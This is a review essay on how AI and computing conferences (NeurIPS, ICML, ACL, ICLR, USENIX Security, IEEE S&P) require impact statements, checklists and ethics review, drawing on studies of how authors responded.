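In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) describe what such a rule might achieve and how it might go wrong. Carolyn Ashurst also worked on the later dataset, which makes it fairly easy to compare the predictions with the results.

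The first hope was that the statements would reveal risks sooner, including some that would otherwise go unnoticed, because AI researchers know their methods' weaknesses better than outsiders do. There is little evidence that they did. The most frequent concerns were bias, robustness and privacy, which the field already knew about. But word counts and common themes are bad at finding rare warnings, so the 1,898 statements could still include an important one.

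Earlier warning was supposed to lead researchers to change direction, companies to release better products and governments to prepare policies. This is the hope that matters most for research design, but none of the studies tested it.

There is more evidence of reflection. Nine in ten papers contained some attempt at a statement, though an attempt can be two bland sentences, and some survey respondents said that writing it had made them think. Prunkl and colleagues also hoped for coordination, with the statements showing where the community agreed about risks and bringing in other disciplines. The dataset does show which worries are common. Ashurst and colleagues report that 16% of survey respondents sought outside support, though that need not have come from another field.

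The best-documented risk is that researchers give superficial answers. Prunkl and colleagues had reason to expect this because of an earlier British experiment that required nanoscience researchers to list their projects' risks in a grant application. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. Those who considered larger impacts had involved specialists from other disciplines. At NeurIPS, most authors wrote about a paragraph, usually without outside help. Two sentences may be enough for a minor technical improvement, but the low effort that authors reported and the omissions that Nanayakkara and colleagues found both suggest that many answers were superficial.

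Prunkl and colleagues also feared that researchers would come to see ethics as trivial, or resent it. The survey found resentment, but there was no earlier survey to show whether the requirement caused it or led researchers to express resentment they already felt.

The evidence for polarisation is weaker. Prunkl and colleagues worried that the community might divide along political or institutional lines, or between those with and without resources. Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents did disagree about the requirement, splitting 56% to 44% against "broader impact" as the right framing. But the split was similar in academia and industry, among people who had submitted papers and people who hadn't, and among theorists, which looks like ordinary disagreement within each group. The survey collected no information on politics, and 50 people are too few to rule out a deeper division.

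The statements could have given readers false assurance that somebody had checked the risks, since authors wrote more about benefits than harms and many felt confident without knowing how reviewers would judge them. No study surveyed readers about what they believed, so whether this happened is unknown.

### Can theorists foresee how others will use their work?

Theorists in the survey most often complained, reasonably, that their work was so far from any application that writing about its consequences was speculation. Prunkl and colleagues agree that foreseeing the uses of basic AI research is "notoriously difficult", because one technique can serve many purposes. They add that even social scientists who specialise in this struggle to do it.

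NeurIPS had partly addressed the objection by letting theorists opt out. Three-quarters of theory papers included some discussion anyway, which shows that their authors were willing to try, but not that they foresaw the effects of their work.

A better reply comes from the conference's own rules. Under the 2020 call, a paper presenting a new algorithm was to include at least an illustration of how the algorithm might eventually be applied. Someone who can sketch a use to get published can usually also say who would suffer if it failed. Like Hecht and colleagues' argument about claims of benefit, this reply doesn't apply to a theorem whose author promises no use.

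A theorist who can't predict how a result will be used can still describe its limits. Suppose a theorist proves that a method treats two groups equally if the training data represent both. The theorist can't know whether a bank or a hospital will adopt the method, but can warn that the guarantee fails when one group is missing from the data. This warning requires only technical knowledge that theorists already have. A careful paper would probably state that assumption already, though, so an impact statement would add only a sentence on why it matters to people.

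### Should research on ethics be exempt?

NeurIPS required statements from papers on fairness and AI safety too, but several conferences devoted to such work had no such requirement. Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues argue in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) that researchers in this area often assume their work is beneficial and so fail to look for harm. At the time, FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability, referred authors to a general code of ethics but did not explicitly ask them to discuss possible adverse impacts.

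Their case is strong because the field's tools can backfire. A fairness test may help legitimise a system that nobody should build. A study may pay crowdworkers to label harmful content, which can distress them. The researchers can protect their own workers, but if the method succeeds, other teams will copy it, perhaps without the same protections. A statement that covered only the study's conduct would leave out the risk to those teams' workers.

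At NeurIPS, researchers who submitted papers on the social aspects of machine learning hardly ever opted out of the statement, and they wrote the longest ones, at 211 words on average. This suggests that they will write at length when a conference asks them to, but it doesn't show that they were critical of their own work, since they could have written about the harms that their method is meant to prevent.

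Olteanu and colleagues also recommend that authors think about harms separately from mitigations, so that they don't list only the problems they know how to fix. Stanford's later template instead asks for a commitment beside each risk. Both approaches make sense, and a prompt could combine them by asking first for all the harms and then for what the team will do about each, with "nothing yet" as an acceptable answer.

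They follow their own recommendation and include an adverse impact statement. In it they admit that more requirements could overwhelm researchers and discourage them from engaging seriously, or even from doing this kind of research.

### Why NeurIPS dropped the requirement

The separate statement lasted one year. In March 2021 the new programme chairs announced that a checklist, which also covered matters such as reproducibility, would replace it. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) praised the statement as part of "a huge step forward", and NeurIPS (2021) later described the checklist as consolidating the previous year's effort.

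The chairs had read authors' feedback, followed a workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They also hoped that a checklist built into the paper template would make authors think about these issues earlier. Ashurst and colleagues think the backlash may have contributed to the decision, which seems likely given the survey responses.

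Under the new rules, authors could discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors could still fill it with something else. Discussions scattered through papers are also harder to collect, so the 2020 analysis would be hard to repeat for later years.

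Beygelzimer and colleagues did not mention whether the statements had changed anyone's research, and there was little evidence after one year. Prunkl and colleagues note that the requirement came when authors had already finished the work. That was unavoidable in 2020, but researchers planning later projects would have known from the start that they would have to write about harms, and some might have designed their projects differently to have something better to say. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quotes an explanation of the policy, according to which norms were expected to form "over the next several conferences". Although the 2020 results are fair evidence of what authors write at short notice, we can infer little from them about what a permanent requirement would do.

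### ICML still asks for one

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, still has a policy on impact statements. In its author instructions, ICML (2026) refers authors to the call for papers for details.

As recently as 2024, ICML's paper template included a stock sentence that authors could copy word for word if their work had no unusual ethical implications. Authors who used it stated that their paper aimed to advance machine learning and that none of its many potential consequences needed highlighting, without having to name any. If ICML keeps this option, the presence of an impact statement is no evidence that a paper's authors considered a particular harm.

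On the 2026 review form, in ICML (2026), reviewers assess whether authors have adequately discussed the "limitations and potential negative societal impact of their work". Reviewers who think so enter "yes", and those who don't should suggest improvements. According to the form, authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations or negative impact. Because one question covers both topics, a reviewer may enter "yes" for a paper that describes its technical limitations well but contains almost nothing about its effects on society.

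Ethics can affect a paper's acceptance more at ICML than the statement did at NeurIPS. The ICML review form includes "no unaddressed ethical considerations" in its descriptions of the two highest ratings, and lists "incompletely addressed ethical considerations" among its examples of grounds for rejection. ICML's 2025 guidance also told authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in their impact statements.

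ICML's 2026 rules would also make part of the missing research possible. For every accepted paper, the conference publishes the original submission, the final version, the reviews and the authors' replies. An outsider could find the papers whose reviewers criticised the discussion of harm and see what the authors changed. Most changes would probably be to the text, since ICML requires the essential content to stay the same, but an added test on another group of people would also be visible.

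## Checklists and required ethics sections in computing papers

NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist in 2021. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members study software that processes human language, introduced a similar one that December. Some security conferences now require an ethics section in every paper instead of a checklist. Outsiders can count what authors wrote under these rules because published papers are public, unlike most grant proposals.

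### Questions instead of a blank page

In a free-text statement, researchers decide which harms to discuss. With a checklist, they all answer the same questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", often adding a short justification. This makes them less likely to forget a topic and lets readers compare thousands of answers. But most of the questions are about what the paper says, so a "yes" to one of these means only that the paper discusses the topic.

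In 2025, for example, NeurIPS asked whether a paper discusses both potential positive and negative societal impacts. Authors who answered "no" or "not applicable" were supposed to explain why. The student-retention team could truthfully answer "yes" after writing one sentence on each.

ACL's Responsible NLP Checklist (NLP is natural language processing) has five parts:

| Part | Parent question | Detailed questions |
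|---|---|---|
| A | None, since part A applies to every paper | 2, on limitations and risks |
| B | Did you use or create scientific artifacts, such as code, data or models? | 6, including licences, intended use and privacy |
| C | Did you run computational experiments? | 4, including computing power and statistics |
| D | Did you use human annotators or participants? | 5, including pay, consent and ethics approval |
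| E | Did you use AI assistants? | 1, on disclosing their use |

The usual total of 23 questions counts the heading of part A as a parent question.

In item A2 of its checklist, ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for ACL's conferences, asks authors, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Those who answer "yes" should give the section number, and those who answer "no" should explain why or supply the missing information. The guidance lists examples of risks, including disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, and technology that further excludes disadvantaged groups. It also suggests citing earlier work on mitigation, but authors are not asked in A2 what they did about a risk in their own project.

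Some of the other items relate more closely to research design. In B4, authors report what steps they took to check their data for names and offensive content, and in D2, how they recruited and paid participants. A researcher who reads D2 before hiring annotators may well pay them more. But these items mostly protect people involved in the study, and societal risk is covered largely by A2.

### How a "no" closes off the rest

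The *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* completed for a short paper at a 2024 ACL conference shows how the parent questions work. This slightly older version of ACL Rolling Review's form had 19 detailed questions.

In part A, the authors answered "yes" on limitations and pointed to section 8. They answered "no" on risks and wrote, "We cannot think of any potential risk of our work." They answered "no" to using or creating artifacts, which let them skip all six questions in part B. In part C, they answered "yes" to running experiments and gave a section or appendix for each of the four questions. They answered "no" on human participants and AI assistants, which let them skip the questions in parts D and E. The "no" answers on artifacts, human participants and AI assistants removed 12 of the 19 detailed questions.

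The "no" in part B was probably a mistake, because in part C the authors reported using existing software packages, and ACL Rolling Review counts code as an artifact. A "yes" would have led them to questions about licences, intended use and personal data, but someone reading only part B couldn't tell that anything was missing.

The authors could not skip the question about risks (A2), because it doesn't depend on the answer to another question. But they could answer it in one sentence, or tick "not applicable" and write nothing.

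### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of all 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, one of ACL's main conferences. The main track had 1,809 of these papers, and the other 1,405 were in Findings, a companion publication for papers that reviewers consider narrower or less thoroughly tested. Each checklist had 23 answers, for a total of 73,922. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers and found three errors in the 2,911 extracted items they checked by hand.

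Their main results come from the main track alone, and some of the denominators are much smaller than 73,922:

| Result | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications for "no" that were brief or empty | 44.9% | 2,074 "no" answers that needed a justification |
| Checklists that contradicted themselves | 15.5% (281) | 1,809 checklists |
| Authors who "dismissed" risks under A2 | 53% | Apparently the same 1,809 |
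| "No" answers to A2 with no reason given | 17.1% | 223 "no" answers |

Jinnath and Zhao called a justification "brief" if it had one to ten words, and counted 721 brief and 213 empty ones. By this measure, the 2024 authors' ten-word sentence about risk is inadequate, but would have been adequate with one more word. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word answer can be perfectly good. "We used no personal data" is a complete answer to some questions. The 213 empty justifications, about 10% of the total, are better evidence of carelessness.

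A checklist contains a contradiction if its authors answered "no" to a parent question and "yes" to one of the detailed questions under it. According to the paper's abstract, 6% of checklists contained a contradiction, but the paper's own counts give 15.5% in the main track, and it reports 18.1% in Findings. More than half of the main-track cases involved part B. Some authors may not have realised that their dataset was an "artifact". The 2024 form would have passed this test, because its authors left part B blank and the conflicting answer was in part C.

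### What does a "no" show about the research?

The 53% is the most striking result, but "dismissing" is too strong a word for it. The 53% amounts to about 960 of the 1,809 papers, and Jinnath and Zhao mention only 223 "no" answers to A2, so most of the other 740 or so seem to have ticked "not applicable". Some authors probably wanted to avoid the question. Others may have studied grammar or tested a statistical method, and ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, because "not applicable" needs no explanation. The figure would be much more informative if ACL asked for a reason, as NeurIPS does.

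Even a plain "no" to A2 means only that the paper doesn't discuss risks. If the student-retention team brought in its specialist and tested the system on different groups, but left risk out of the paper to save space, it should still answer "no". A team that changed nothing about its research could answer "yes" after adding a sentence about bias.

A "yes" answer can also be wrong. Jinnath and Zhao found papers that cited their limitations section under A2 when it covered only technical details. They retrieved the text for about 91% of the section references but did not have time to check how often it answered the question. That check would be much better than counting words because it would show how many authors actually named a risk.

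Jinnath and Zhao also conclude that authors treat ethics as an afterthought, because "yes" answers were much rarer in part D than in the parts on data and experiments. This is weak evidence, since papers that used no annotators or participants have nothing to report in part D. Their comparison between A2, the question about risks, and the question about AI assistants is stronger evidence. Authors who answered "no" on disclosing their use of AI left the reason blank in 3.1% of cases, compared with 17.1% for risks. Perhaps it is easier to write "we only used it for grammar" than to explain why a paper doesn't discuss risk.

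### More "yes" answers and more acceptances

An earlier study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), analysed the checklists of 10,405 submissions, including rejected papers, to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist covered only whether others could repeat the experiments, with items on code, data and computing power, and had no question about societal risk.

Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues grouped the papers by number of "yes" answers, and that number explained about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). It would predict much less well whether a single paper was accepted, because grouping averages out most of the differences between papers.

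Ticking "yes" may not be what gets papers accepted. A careful team with plenty of computing power can repeat its experiments and report error bars, so it can honestly tick "yes" more often, and it will probably also write a better paper. The type of paper matters too. Papers based on newly collected data had an acceptance rate about 5 percentage points lower than the rest, even though most of them described how the data was collected.

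The 664 papers whose authors answered "yes" to every question are the best evidence against a direct effect of checklist answers on acceptance. Their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below the average for their conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box to get through the form, and infer that reviewers judged the papers rather than their checklist answers.

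Authors also overstate what they have done. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors reported that their code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7%. Claims to have discussed risks may be at least as unreliable, since they are harder to check than a link to code.

The study contains some evidence that a checklist can change papers. Magnusson and colleagues compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and found that authors reported eight of ten items more often after it was introduced. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand, while authors supplied the later figures themselves. After the initial increase, reporting hardly changed from one conference to the next. Adding the number of training runs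 to an appendix changes the paper but not the research, unless a team does more runs because of the checklist.

### Is it just box-ticking?

One criticism of checklists is that authors fill them in because they have to, without thinking about their research. Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) write in *ACL Ready* that authors often complete the checklist at the last moment, but do not measure how often. Their tool uses a language model to read the paper and draft the answers, which takes 44 seconds on average. Twelve of the 13 people who tested it found it useful. Galarnyk and colleagues want authors to check the drafts and use them to reflect on their work, but a hurried author could submit them unread. The only part authors must complete themselves is the one about whether they used AI assistants.

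ACL's main reply is that the form is for teaching. When it introduced the checklist, in ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021), it said the aim was "to inform and educate". It now tells authors to consult the checklist as early as possible, because some items, such as ethics approval, belong at the beginning of a project. Magnusson and colleagues similarly suggest that checklists may matter most in the long run as guidance for people writing their first papers. This is plausible, and a study of last-minute answers can't refute it, because a student who learns from one year's form to budget for fair pay will design the next project differently but tick the same box as everyone else. However, none of these studies followed researchers from one project to the next, so there is no direct evidence for it.

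At two of the conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied, 77% of reviewers found the reproducibility checklist somewhat or very useful. That is a good reason to keep such a form, but it is little evidence about A2, which was not on the checklist.

Another reply is that publishing the answers will make authors take more care. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publication, and ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) gave greater care as one reason for the new policy. The EMNLP results look discouraging, but they are not a fair test, and later conferences will provide a better one. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors knew their answers would be public, but the announcement came in June 2025 and addressed authors planning to commit papers to the conference, a step that follows peer review. Many of them had probably completed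 the form before the announcement.

ACL could also enforce its existing rules. It says it will reject papers without review if their authors systematically fail to give sections or reasons, and may do the same for misleading answers. It accepts a "no" with a proper justification, as it should, because authors who fear rejection for a "no" will tick "yes". But all 213 empty justifications were in accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao recommend changing the form so that it doesn't accept empty justifications and disables the detailed questions after a "no" to the parent question. These easy changes would remove most of the errors they counted, but wouldn't make anyone think harder about risk. They also suggest a minimum word count, which would mainly make answers longer. Their proposal that reviewers look more closely at A2 is more promising, though it would add to reviewers' work.

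### Researchers' concerns and the public's

Many ACL authors also write an ethics statement in their own words. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 of these statements from papers published in 2022 and 2023. The most frequent concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and environmental impact. More than a third of the papers named no concern. The team also sorted the 2023 statements by type. The most common type was a disclaimer, such as a statement that the authors followed ACL's code of ethics or paid their annotators fairly.

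Karamolegkou and colleagues then surveyed 200 people, both professionals and ordinary users of language technology. The two groups worried about bias and misinformation to a similar degree. But ordinary users also raised matters that rarely or never appeared in the statements, such as isolation, over-dependence on AI and loss of creativity. About a quarter of them mentioned unemployment, compared with only ten of the 1,580 statements. (That is 0.6%, not the 0.006% printed in the paper.)

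The survey can't represent the public very well. Karamolegkou and colleagues recruited people through social media and mailing lists and didn't record where they lived, and most respondents were between 20 and 40. The survey was also about language technology in general, while an ethics statement is about one paper. A researcher who slightly improves a translation method may worry a lot about translators' jobs and still see no reason to mention them. Some risks, such as leaks of private information, came up more often among the professionals surveyed than in the statements, so at least part of the gap seems to come from the difference in setting.

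Still, if every author reasons this way, almost no paper will mention a harm that thousands of papers cause together. The guidance may add to the problem by shaping what authors write about, as Stanford's table of common risks may. ACL's current examples for A2 include most of the concerns that were common in the statements, but not unemployment.

### Security conferences that require an ethics section

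Security researchers often build tools that criminals could use, so they have a particular reason to write about harm. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared that year's ethics rules at six security conferences. Two of them, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), require an ethics section in every paper. USENIX Security asks for much more:

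| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | Not listed |
| Weighing of harms and benefits | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
| Mitigations | Required, or a list of the risks that remain | Conditional or encouraged |
| Can reject papers that don't comply | Yes | Yes |

USENIX Security also expects authors to state why they decided to go ahead with the research. This is unusual because it treats abandoning the project as a real option. By the time authors write the statement, though, they can only decide whether and how to publish.

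To see what authors had been reporting, Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on offensive-security AI agents, which attack computer networks on their own to find weaknesses. They found 35 through a database search and 19 by following citations of two early papers, one of which was their own.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment and its immediate targets | 49 | 91% |
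| Possible misuse of the system | 31 | 57% |
| A titled ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| At least one concrete mitigation of misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Concrete countermeasures for defenders, specific to AI attackers | 4 | 7% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and a decision to proceed | 4 | 7% |

Another 17 papers had ethical remarks scattered through the text, and 13 gave defenders general security advice. The 15% covers the specific countermeasures, restricting access to the system for security reasons, and telling a vendor about a flaw.

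The gap between 91% and 15% resembles the confusion at Stanford between IRB questions and societal risk. These researchers took care to keep their agents from doing damage during the study, but few described how to protect people from others who might use the same agents later.

Of the 31 authors who mentioned misuse, 7 reported a concrete mitigation, compared with 1 of the 23 who did not mention it. With so few papers, this difference could easily be due to chance. Either way, more than three-quarters of the authors who mentioned misuse reported no concrete mitigation.

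Some researchers may have done more than they reported. In 23 papers the authors didn't say whether they had released their system, and some may have kept it private for safety. Happe and Cito therefore describe their results as gaps in reporting and don't judge the researchers' conduct. They also did a very generous count, in which unexplained silence about release and general security advice both qualified as countermeasures. This raised the number of papers with countermeasures to 38 of 54.

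The study can't show whether the new rules work, because most of the papers predate them and many appeared at other conferences or only as preprints. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might suffer harm. This seems right for IEEE S&P. USENIX Security puts more pressure on authors by making them either offer a mitigation or admit in print that a risk remains, but the admission is enough to comply.

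Happe and Cito want conferences to ask for concrete steps to contain misuse, including how authors release their systems and what defenders can do. Both can still change when a paper is finished, so it is sensible to ask about them. Their audit also provides a baseline for papers written under the 2026 rules. The share with a titled ethics section will almost certainly rise, because two of the conferences require one. An increase in the 15% would be much better evidence that the rules had changed what researchers do.

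## Ethics review at NeurIPS and ICLR: what authors did after an objection

Ethics review gives someone the chance to object to a paper, whereas authors can complete a checklist or an ethics section without hearing from anyone who disagrees with them. At NeurIPS, a peer reviewer flags the paper and specialist ethics reviewers then comment on it. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), they judge whether the concern is valid and whether the authors have done enough to address it, though the authors need not remove the risk completely. The authors can reply. Under NeurIPS's current rules (2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject it on ethical grounds alone.

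An objection identifies something specific that outsiders can check in the next version. If a reviewer complains that a dataset includes people's names, anyone who has the next version can see whether the names are still there.

### NeurIPS 2021: eight conditional acceptances and one rejection

In 2020, NeurIPS sent only a few technically strong papers to ethics reviewers. In 2021 it sent them every flagged paper, so that researchers whose papers were rejected would also get advice. Bengio, Raji and colleagues, who ran the process, report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%.

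The ethics reviewers often recommended only that authors discuss an issue more fully. In other cases they recommended extra experiments, a different dataset, or limits on who could get the data and code. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors carried out the recommended mitigations, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A separate track for datasets also rejected a paper, partly for ethical reasons. In its latest call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says it has given authors in this position substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

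The eight conditional acceptances are good evidence that authors acted on the objections, because the chairs withheld full acceptance until they were satisfied. But Bengio and colleagues don't list the conditions, so some may have required only new text.

A flag is a weak sign that a paper has an ethical problem. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. NeurIPS also gave 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only 3 of the same papers. When two specialist ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%.

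In 2021, some NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers because they thought the results were badly presented or suspected plagiarism, which the chairs handle separately. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022) that 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track in 2022 had no apparent ethical issue. In both years, the chairs also searched for terms such as "surveillance" and found problematic papers that nobody had flagged.

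Trends in flags are hard to interpret. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the flag rate in the datasets track had fallen from 25% to 11% in a year, and its ethics chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the wording of the form also affects what reviewers flag. In 2023 the conference began requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern. Flags for discrimination, bias or fairness rose from 47 to 122, although the number of flagged papers in that track rose only from 362 to 395.

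### Whom authors held responsible

In 2021, NeurIPS no longer required papers to discuss their impact on society, but 768 of those it published, about a third, did so. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of these discussions for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022). They examined whether the authors seemed to think they could do anything about harm, and whom the authors held responsible for it.

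| What the statement contained | Statements | Share of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive impacts, although the conference had asked about negative ones | 84 | 36% |
| Harm from using the method in the wrong setting | 41 | 18% |
| Harm from malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| A proposed mitigation | 26 | 11% |
| A claim that theoretical work has no negative impact on society | 18 | 8% |
| A mitigation the authors had already carried out | 5 | 2% |

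One of the five statements in the last row discussed the environmental impact of training large models, which its authors said they had reduced with a faster algorithm. The algorithm sounds like the main point of the paper, so NeurIPS's question about harm probably wasn't why they developed it.

Authors often passed responsibility to someone else. Some told practitioners to use the method with care, without explaining what care would involve. Others attributed the problems to their whole subfield. In a paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, the authors wrote that such methods can have problems with fairness and privacy but that their work added no new ones. A few left the harms to future research. Liu and colleagues worry that authors who describe harms as beyond their control may become more convinced that they aren't responsible for them. They didn't test this, but if they are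 right, writing a statement could make some researchers less likely to change their work.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, were private.

Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews and removing something in only 6. In 49 reviews, they asked authors to identify or discuss an issue. In 26, they asked for something closer to mitigation, though this could still mean discussing possible protections more fully. Authors could therefore often do everything a reviewer asked by changing only the text.

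Reviewers sometimes excused authors as well. In 14 reviews they described the problem as affecting a whole field, and some gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. One reviewer argued that the use of two questionable but established datasets was not a matter for a single set of authors.

Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and each time they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One team had used a dataset of 80 million small images that the dataset's creators had withdrawn. After an ethics reviewer objected, the team promised to use another dataset, and explained that it had chosen the old one only because an earlier paper had used it. If the team kept its promise, it changed the design of its research, with fairly little effort. But Liu and colleagues studied only the replies and not what authors did afterwards, and the conference verified changes only for conditional acceptances.

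### ICLR's optional statement

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, makes ethics statements optional. In its 2027 guidelines, ICLR encourages authors to include one if they "feel that their paper submission raises questions" about its Code of Ethics. The statement can be up to a page long and doesn't count towards the length limit. Suggested topics include harmful applications, bias, privacy and the release of datasets. Because the statement is optional, authors who have thought least about harm are probably the least likely to write one. ICLR does require a statement on the use of AI.

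All authors must acknowledge ICLR's code of ethics, which says that research should minimise negative consequences. ICLR can reject work that violates the code.

Reviewers can flag a paper whether or not it includes an ethics statement, but an ethics specialist doesn't always look at the flagged paper. In its account of the 2023 process, ICLR says that five chairs sorted 190 flagged papers and that its ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. The conference gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. A lower-scoring paper might therefore be flagged and rejected without its authors hearing from an ethics specialist. For five papers, the authors had to address the committee's concerns before the conference fully accepted their work.

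### Following flagged papers to the next version

ICLR publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, with their reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (September 2026), Kento Nishi and three colleagues used these records to study what authors did about a reviewer's ethics objection once the original reviewers had no more say over the paper. They didn't compare papers with and without ethics statements, so their results can't show whether writing a statement changes research.

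They began with all the submissions from 2021 to 2026 and narrowed them down:

| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submissions | 47,893 |
| Submissions with an ethics flag | 2,498 |
| Flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew | 1,857 |
| Papers with a later public version that the team could identify | 446 |

The public records for 2021 contain no flags, so the flagged papers all date from 2022 or later. To find later versions, the team searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for similar titles, authors and abstracts, and found 6,618 candidates. The team kept the 601 best matches and read each pair of papers to check that both came from the same project, which left 446 pairs.

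For each of these, Nishi and colleagues found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They distinguished methods (data, models, evaluations and experimental design) from procedures (consent, release, access, oversight and governance). A change to either is a design change. They then sorted the resubmissions into five categories:

| Category | What the authors did | Resubmissions | Share |
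|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | Left the concern unaddressed | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | Changed claims, limitations or the discussion of harm, but not the work itself | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | Changed both in response to the concern | 57 | 13% |
| Primarily procedures | Changed mostly consent, release, access or oversight | 14 | 3% |
| Primarily methods | Changed mostly data, models or evaluation | 5 | 1% |

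In 76 of the 446 cases (17%), authors made a design change, visible to outsiders, that addressed the reviewer's concern. Some added safety evaluations, new data annotation procedures, or checks for leakage, which usually means test data ending up in a model's training data. Others introduced consent or IRB review, removed identifying details, or changed how they released their data. Nishi and colleagues don't say how common each kind of change was. Consent and IRB review mainly protect a study's participants, so the share of authors who addressed societal risk may be well below 17%.

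Still, this is stronger evidence of change than the Stanford survey or a "yes" on a checklist, because it doesn't depend on what authors say about themselves. The four researchers did have to use judgement, especially in deciding whether authors had changed their methods or only their rhetoric. They met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed.

### Concessions that disappeared

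Comparing two versions shows what authors changed but not why, so Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases. They chose 11 in which the research appeared to have changed, 8 in which it did not, and 6 in which the relevant practice was already in place before the flag.

Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, but left these out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues think this happens because reviewers lose their leverage. During the discussion period a reviewer can still raise the paper's score, so authors have a reason to agree. After a rejection they face new reviewers, who may never mention the concern. This fits the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees rarely flagged the same paper. Some authors may also have decided on reflection that the reviewer was wrong. Nishi and colleagues don't say how many of the 25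 teams dropped a concession, and they picked the cases for variety, so we can't estimate the rate from their study.

In most of these cases, only one of the paper's three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics scored the paper higher than reviewers who hadn't mentioned the concern. Authors who wanted such a paper accepted next time had good reason to address the technical complaints first.

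Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 researchers to an interview. Three agreed, too few to show how common their attitudes are. One described adding a table and more metrics, and said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third called it "really about an editorial process", although this researcher's team had also done substantial new research, recruiting 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. It isn't clear whether the ethics flag contributed to that decision.

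### Is 17% too high or too low?

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could be underestimating the effect of flags, because a team that abandons its project over a flag leaves no resubmission to study. They found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers, or 76%. If 294 of those teams had given up because of the flag, projects that changed course, counting the abandoned ones, would have been as common as those that didn't. 294 seems like a lot, since authors also give up on rejected papers because the results are weak.

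Many of the missing papers may not have appeared yet. Of the 2,498 flagged papers, 1,100 came from the 2026 conference, so their authors had had only months to publish a new version. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which looked several years after the decisions, traced 680 (54%) of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. If a team completely redesigned its project, the new paper would also be harder to find by title and abstract. Both problems would make the 17% figure too low.

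The study leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted. A few had to be revised to satisfy the ethics committee first, so the study omits the cases in which the conference had the most power over authors. The 17% figure is therefore too low as a measure of what ethics review achieves at its strongest. The average for accepted papers could still be lower than 17%, because in 2023 ICLR accepted other flagged papers without requiring further revisions.

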